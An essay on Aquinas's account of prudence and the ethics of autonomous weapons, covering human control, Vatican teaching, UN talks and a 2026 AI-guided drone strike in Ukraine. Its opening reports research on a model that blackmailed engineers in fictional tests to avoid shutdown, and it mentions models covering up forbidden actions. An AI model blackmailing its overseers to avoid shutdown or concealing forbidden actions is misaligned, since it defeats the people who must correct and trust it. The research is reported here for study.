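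Developers of language models now have some evidence on how far trained character carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Anthropic's model Claude, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in earlier fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

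The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. This set worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct.

This helps Howard's case, because what the model learned by giving advice carried over to its own actions. It also counts against the simplest version of his plan, since examples of good conduct did little without the reasons. The success may not extend far, either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is a serious weakness in a weapon, because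 soldiers most need prudence in situations they weren't trained for.

### Whether a general-purpose agent has a will

Reichberg and Syse assumed in 2021 that machine intelligence would remain "highly selective in its operations" for the foreseeable future. They treated AI as a tool, without self-awareness or the ability to set goals. The assumption about narrowness no longer holds, because leading models are now general-purpose agents that plan long tasks, choose intermediate goals and sometimes act against their instructions. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In 2021 it seemed hard to imagine a machine that departed from its orders. These cases make it easier to imagine, although they involved misconduct rather than mercy.

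This change does not affect the premise about the will, because Reichberg and Syse hold that no amount of cognitive sophistication would produce a will. Aquinas gives a reason for this view when he distinguishes choosing a good thing from choosing it because it is good. Only the second involves a rightly ordered desire. A model trained to spare civilians may reliably pick the right action, but on Aquinas's view it would not thereby desire the action as good, however capable it became.

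But this also makes the premise hard to test. Even if observers find that a system consistently gives weight to civilians' lives, they cannot easily check whether it wants the civilians to live. Someone who thinks a will is just a stable disposition to pursue some things and avoid others could say that a well-trained agent has at least the beginnings of a will.

Reichberg and Syse are slightly more cautious about free will, which they call "in all probability impossible" for a machine. They argue that a machine is bound by its architecture, and that people usually stop calling it autonomous once they understand how it works. People might also stop calling human beings autonomous if neuroscientists understood the brain well enough, unless the will is more than the brain's activity. Aquinas believed that it was. Readers who share his view of the soul have good reason to accept the third premise,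 but others will need a different argument.

### What follows if machines lack prudence

Even if machines lack prudence, they might still behave reliably, and many human soldiers lack it too. Aquinas says that the wicked cannot have prudence in the full sense, and that the young cannot have acquired it, since that takes experience and time. Yet he does not conclude that the young must not fight, and armies rely heavily on them. Umbrello and De Bellis, by contrast, cite the volatility of human soldiers as a reason to replace them with autonomous weapons, so long as the weapons are ethical.

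A defender of the argument from will could reply by citing article 2 of question 50. Aquinas says that a subject, unlike an inanimate thing, carries out a command by moving himself through his own free will, so the subject needs some prudence to obey well. His prudence resembles the skill of someone who works under a master craftsman, while the ruler's resembles the master's skill. So even a nineteen-year-old private partly directs what he does, and he can learn from it. This also helps explain how a virtue that Aquinas assigns mainly to the commander can support a conclusion about combatants in general.

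The strength of the argument depends on what "trustworthy" means. A weapon may be trustworthy in the sense that tests show it doing what its users expect, and the argument does not rule that out. But soldiers also trust a comrade to do the right thing when something unforeseen happens. The argument is much stronger for this second kind of trust, because tests can cover only the conditions that someone thought of, and battle produces others.

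Even if a machine has no prudence, it does not follow that nobody may use it. In New Advent's text of the passage on obedience, Aquinas says that inanimate things do not govern themselves, and that whether they move rightly is "in the power of their movers". He was not discussing weapons, but applied to them, the remark suggests that a machine's lack of prudence demands more of whoever launches it. It does not settle whether that person may do so. In the lecture *Applying Just War Principles in Contemporary Warfare*, Krom (2026), another scholar of Aquinas, holds that technology cannot replace moral judgment. That view is also compatible with some uses of autonomous weapons, provided that people make the judgment.

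Biggar takes roughly this position. He agrees that nobody can expect prudence of a weapon, and he expects a fully autonomous one to act imprudently. His reasons are practical. How much risk to civilians is proportionate depends on changing circumstances, so programmers cannot set a fixed number of acceptable deaths. A weapon would also find it hard to recognise a genuine surrender. Better AI could weaken these reasons, but it would not affect the argument from will.

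Yet Biggar thinks launching such a weapon could be right if the threat were grave enough, and if those responsible had faced the worst that might happen and decided they could bear it. If the risk is too great, he says, they should accept defeat.

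## Which lethal decisions may be delegated, and under what control

Biggar would let a commander launch a weapon that is likely to act imprudently, but only if the commander has reckoned with the worst it might do. How bad that could be depends on how much he has delegated to the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

In military writing, the "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and attacking. In their 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse follow the defence analyst Paul Scharre in distinguishing three degrees of human presence in it. A person is in the loop when the system can find targets and propose an attack but cannot fire until that person approves. A person is on the loop when the system attacks by itself unless that person vetoes the attack. A person is out of the loop when they only activate the system, which then carries out its task without communicating with them. An army could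 set the same weapon to run in any of these three ways.

Armed forces have practical reasons for removing people from the control of weapons. A remotely piloted vehicle needs at least one operator and a radio link, which an enemy can jam and which may not work deep under the sea. It also reacts only as fast as its pilot, which is too slow for a swarm of drones or an incoming missile.

Whether a person is in the loop is a poor measure of how much control they have. Israel's Harpy operates with humans out of the loop, destroying radar installations within a set radius that no one has individually selected in advance. But the person who launches it knows what kind of object it will attack and roughly where. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each name on a list, and no way to check it, is in the loop but may have less control over who dies.

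Reichberg and Syse assume that AI is a tool, even when it runs autonomously. They conclude that the people who proposed, designed, operated or directed the system are responsible for any wrong that results, and cannot excuse themselves by saying that the machine decided.

This is clearest for a machine whose designers have foreseen every situation and programmed a response to each. Reichberg and Syse acknowledge that such a machine suits only very narrow settings. A weapon for an ordinary battlefield would have to evaluate situations that nobody foresaw, and its software would be written by large teams, with no single programmer understanding all of it. Responsibility would then fall on many people, each with a small part in the outcome and partial knowledge of it. We can tell from the premise whom to question after a wrongful killing, but not how much blame each person deserves. An officer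 who launched the weapon knowing that he could not predict its behaviour cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse, because he is answerable for taking the risk.

### Dignity and shared risk

Some critics hold that a machine should never kill a soldier, even one whom a human opponent could rightly kill. Johnson and Axinn, whom Reichberg and Syse quote, compare a robot to a "high-tech mousetrap" and say that a human being must be treated with more dignity than a mouse. This objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility in war is still a relation between persons. Soldiers attack an enemy as someone who is trying to kill them and can understand the reason for the attack, and a machine cannot relate to anyone in this way.

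Reichberg and Syse reply that this picture belongs to chivalry, and that many people now regard their enemies as terrorists or criminals. They also note that the argument would rule out high-altitude bombing, roadside bombs and booby traps, which kill just as impersonally. Few people want to ban those unless they endanger civilians indiscriminately. The point about terrorists is weak, since people may be wrong to see their enemies that way. The comparison with bombing is much stronger, because anyone who accepts bombing from 10,000 metres needs to explain why it is a greater indignity when a machine chooses the target.

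Johnson and Axinn allow an exception for defensive systems, such as air defences or armed turrets that fire on anyone who enters a forbidden zone. They reason that an intruder is presumably hostile if the army has announced the zone well in advance. Reichberg and Syse find the distinction useful but think it undermines Johnson and Axinn's argument. If a warning makes killing by machine acceptable, they argue, then a publicly known war is itself a warning, and every soldier who steps onto the battlefield has entered the zone. This criticism succeeds for combatants, but it does not justify killing civilians, who have not stepped onto the battlefield and may simply live where the fighting is.

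The argument from shared risk starts from what the political theorist Michael Walzer called the moral equality of combatants. On this view, soldiers on both sides are instruments of their states and fight under the same rules. Their right to kill comes from self-defence. A soldier may kill an enemy who is personally innocent because each threatens the other. The legal scholar Paul Kahn concluded that a side that takes no risk loses this right, so an army that sent only robots against human soldiers might win but would have no right to kill them.

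Reichberg and Syse report one reply, which is to deny that combatants are morally equal. If the right to kill depends on the justice of the cause, the just side may fight without risk to itself, so long as its weapons spare civilians. The military ethicist James Cook offers a simpler reply that keeps moral equality. He thinks people should not romanticise danger and death, and that an army that can protect its soldiers better ought to do so.

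Cook's reply seems sufficient, since nobody thinks that a soldier forfeits his rights by wearing better armour than his enemy. The argument from shared risk also has little support in Aquinas, for whom a soldier may kill because a ruler with a just cause has entrusted him with the sword, not because he is exposed to danger. If neither dignity nor shared risk rules out autonomous weapons, the case against them depends mainly on whether people can keep enough control over what the weapons do.

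### Leo's three requirements

In paragraph 200 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo sets three requirements for military AI. People must be able to trace each decision, so that someone remains accountable for it. Lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). And states need a common framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

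Reichberg told katolsk.no that he supports all three. He added that using AI in military operations is not necessarily wrong. The Church teaches that nobody should ever use nuclear or biological weapons, but he thinks AI can be used for good or evil. He gave air defence as a good use because it protects people from missiles. He also said that "control" does not have to mean continuous human intervention.

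That last remark must be reconciled with Reichberg and Syse's 2021 argument that a machine without a will cannot be a trustworthy substitute for a human combatant. Air defence is easy enough to reconcile with this argument, because people have decided in advance what the system should destroy, and nobody has to judge a missile's character or intentions. The system can still make a terrible mistake, such as shooting down an airliner, so the operators have to know what else flies in that airspace and be able to switch the system off.

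Reichberg and Syse observe that an ordinary tool extends its user's intentions, whereas an AI system can reach decisions that look self-sufficient and even superior to the user's. A reasonable general test based on this distinction, though not one Reichberg states, is whether the people who launched a weapon had already settled the morally difficult questions about the attack. If they knew what it would strike, where and for how long, and who else might be there, they could exercise prudence in advance. If the weapon had to work out who was a combatant, it would be standing in for a soldier in the way the 2021 argument rules out. Reichberg's suggestion that autonomous weapons might have stopped the killing in Rwanda fits this test poorly, because the weapons would have had to tell killers from victims, which was the hard part.

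Leo's wording is stricter. In paragraph 198 he says it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, because moral judgment involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. Read literally, this could forbid even some air defences. The American bishops' conference, in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), describes the weapons at issue as those that find and kill people or destroy infrastructure without human operational intervention. Under that description, the prohibition does not cover missile interceptors, so Reichberg and the pope can agree about them.

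They may still differ over the Harpy, which kills whoever is operating the radar. The Holy See has called at the United Nations for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until states agree on rules for them. A moratorium would temporarily stop acceptable uses as well as unacceptable ones. The case for it is that armies rarely give up a weapon once they depend on it, so it may be too late to act by the time each system proves unacceptable.

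### The talks in Geneva

States are a long way from the framework that Leo wants. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, met in Geneva in November 2026. According to the Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. On 21 November, the delegates agreed to two more years of talks and left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

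Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook, and the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. According to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the states promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They decide by consensus, so any state can block the result. Some observers therefore favour a treaty outside this process. Willing states could agree on a stronger one sooner, but it would not bind the countries that build most of the weapons unless they joined.

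For at least two years, the control of autonomous weapons will depend mostly on national rules and on the judgment of the officers who use them. That gives some urgency to the problem of how officers exercise this judgment. The problem would remain even if every state banned the weapons, because officers could still act on a machine's advice.

### When the machine only recommends

In 2024 Reichberg and Syse listed several ways in which a system that recommends targets can fail, even though it keeps a person in the loop and so seems to meet Leo's demand for human control. The software may have learned accidental features of its training data (overfitting) and may misclassify people. It may also produce more information than an officer can absorb. The officer may trust a recommendation because it comes from a machine (automation bias), or stop checking a system that has usually been right (automation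 complacency).

A hypothetical example shows how these faults combine. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in a district are combatants, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. It will flag 190 combatants, but also 5 per cent of the 9,800 civilians, or 490 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 190 | 10 | 200 |
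| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 28 per cent of the people on the list are combatants, although the supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. Civilians are so much more numerous that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the combatants on the list, even though nearly all combatants are flagged. An officer who hears "95 per cent" and assumes that a flagged person is almost certainly a combatant will approve attacks mostly on civilians.

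Careful human review would help a good deal. If analysts checked all 680 cases against separate evidence, and were also right 95 per cent of the time, they would confirm about 180 combatants and mistakenly confirm about 25 civilians. At half an hour per case, this would take 340 hours. One person spending 20 seconds on each case could finish in under four hours, but would have little chance of finding any errors. Analysts who looked at the same data as the machine would also tend to repeat its mistakes. Because about 25 civilians would remain on the list even after careful review, a commander could not treat it as permission to kill everyone on it.

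People who rely on such a system may also gradually lose the ability to check it, a problem known as deskilling. In 2021 Reichberg and Syse raised this as a research question, asking how soldiers could keep the virtues they need for command while delegating more of the work. They argued that AI makes virtue more pressing because it strains the human soldier's role and competence. They rejected the suggestion that armies should now care less about virtue and more about rules because machines can follow rules.

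Aquinas's view that prudence comes with experience gives a reason to expect the loss. A lieutenant who has spent three years approving software's proposals has had little practice in working out the alternatives. He may do well until the network fails or the enemy learns to deceive the software, when he has to work them out himself. This is an inference from Aquinas, and armies would need to compare officers trained with and without such systems to measure the effect.

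Reichberg and Syse proposed in 2024 that developers test a system rigorously from the start of its design and modify it in light of experience from military training. In 2026 Reichberg added that users need training and an understanding of a system's limits, because AI can undermine their critical judgment. Testing could reveal the error rates in the example above if the test population contained as few combatants as the real district. Training could include deliberately wrong recommendations to see whether officers catch them. Testing and training would do little good, however, if a commander then demanded a hundred targets a day.

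Commanders might resist anything that slows them down, but Cole and colleagues, writing with Reichberg, argue that using AI ethically brings military advantages. It helps with alliances, an army can sustain it, and it improves relations with private companies. This argument is plausible for a country that depends on allies with strict rules, but less likely to persuade a government that does not mind killing civilians.

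### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station.

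The evidence that no pilot was guiding the drone is good but comes almost entirely from Ukrainian officials and experts. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the Times report, the drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, and the half-dozen flying in this group sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, with unencrypted images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. Times reporters photographed the modules in two drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported such drones over the city three days before the strike.

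If these accounts are right, the operators were out of the loop from launch. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' fear that such weapons leave machines to determine what counts as a legitimate target. In this case, people had mostly determined that already by training the system to look for propane tanks and sending it to a petrol station in a city. The drone chose only which object to hit and how to reach it.

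Although the operators could not have foreseen that wall or those three people, they could easily have foreseen that a petrol station would have customers and staff, that burning propane would kill people nearby, and that an experimental drone might miss. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks in these tests, and that the reason was unclear. There is no evidence in the reports that the station supplied army vehicles, but even if it did, its attackers would have had to weigh that against the lives of the people using it.

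By Aquinas's account of prudence, the worst failure came before the launch. The drone's collision with the wall was a failure of craft. A better drone would have reached the tanks and might well have killed more people, so the attack would have been more skilful but no less wrong. The dispute over the moral equality of combatants does not help the attackers either, because the rules that bind both sides protect civilians.

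The lack of a pilot still mattered. Bubynets ran when the drone came down, and a pilot watching through its camera might have seen her and turned it away. It is doubtful that a Russian pilot would have done so, given that Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, but an antenna would have made it possible. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that AI could make weapons safer than shells, which cannot detect what is below them. Developers can train such systems to recognise people, and they could have set this one to break off its attack when it detected any. That would have applied Reichberg's idea of using AI to protect non-combatants, but Kramer describes no such safeguard.

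The strike only partly meets Leo's requirement of traceability. Investigators could read what the drone's makers had trained it to attack, because the module was not encrypted. But they could not learn from it who had chosen the petrol station or approved the test, the people Reichberg and Syse would hold responsible.

Ukraine, too, is testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza reported in August that the tests had caused no known deaths. Reichberg considers Ukraine's defence just, but a just cause would not excuse its commanders from answering the same questions. Before an officer launches a drone to hunt for military trucks, he has to find out whether civilians drive similar trucks on that road, since he may be unable to call it back.
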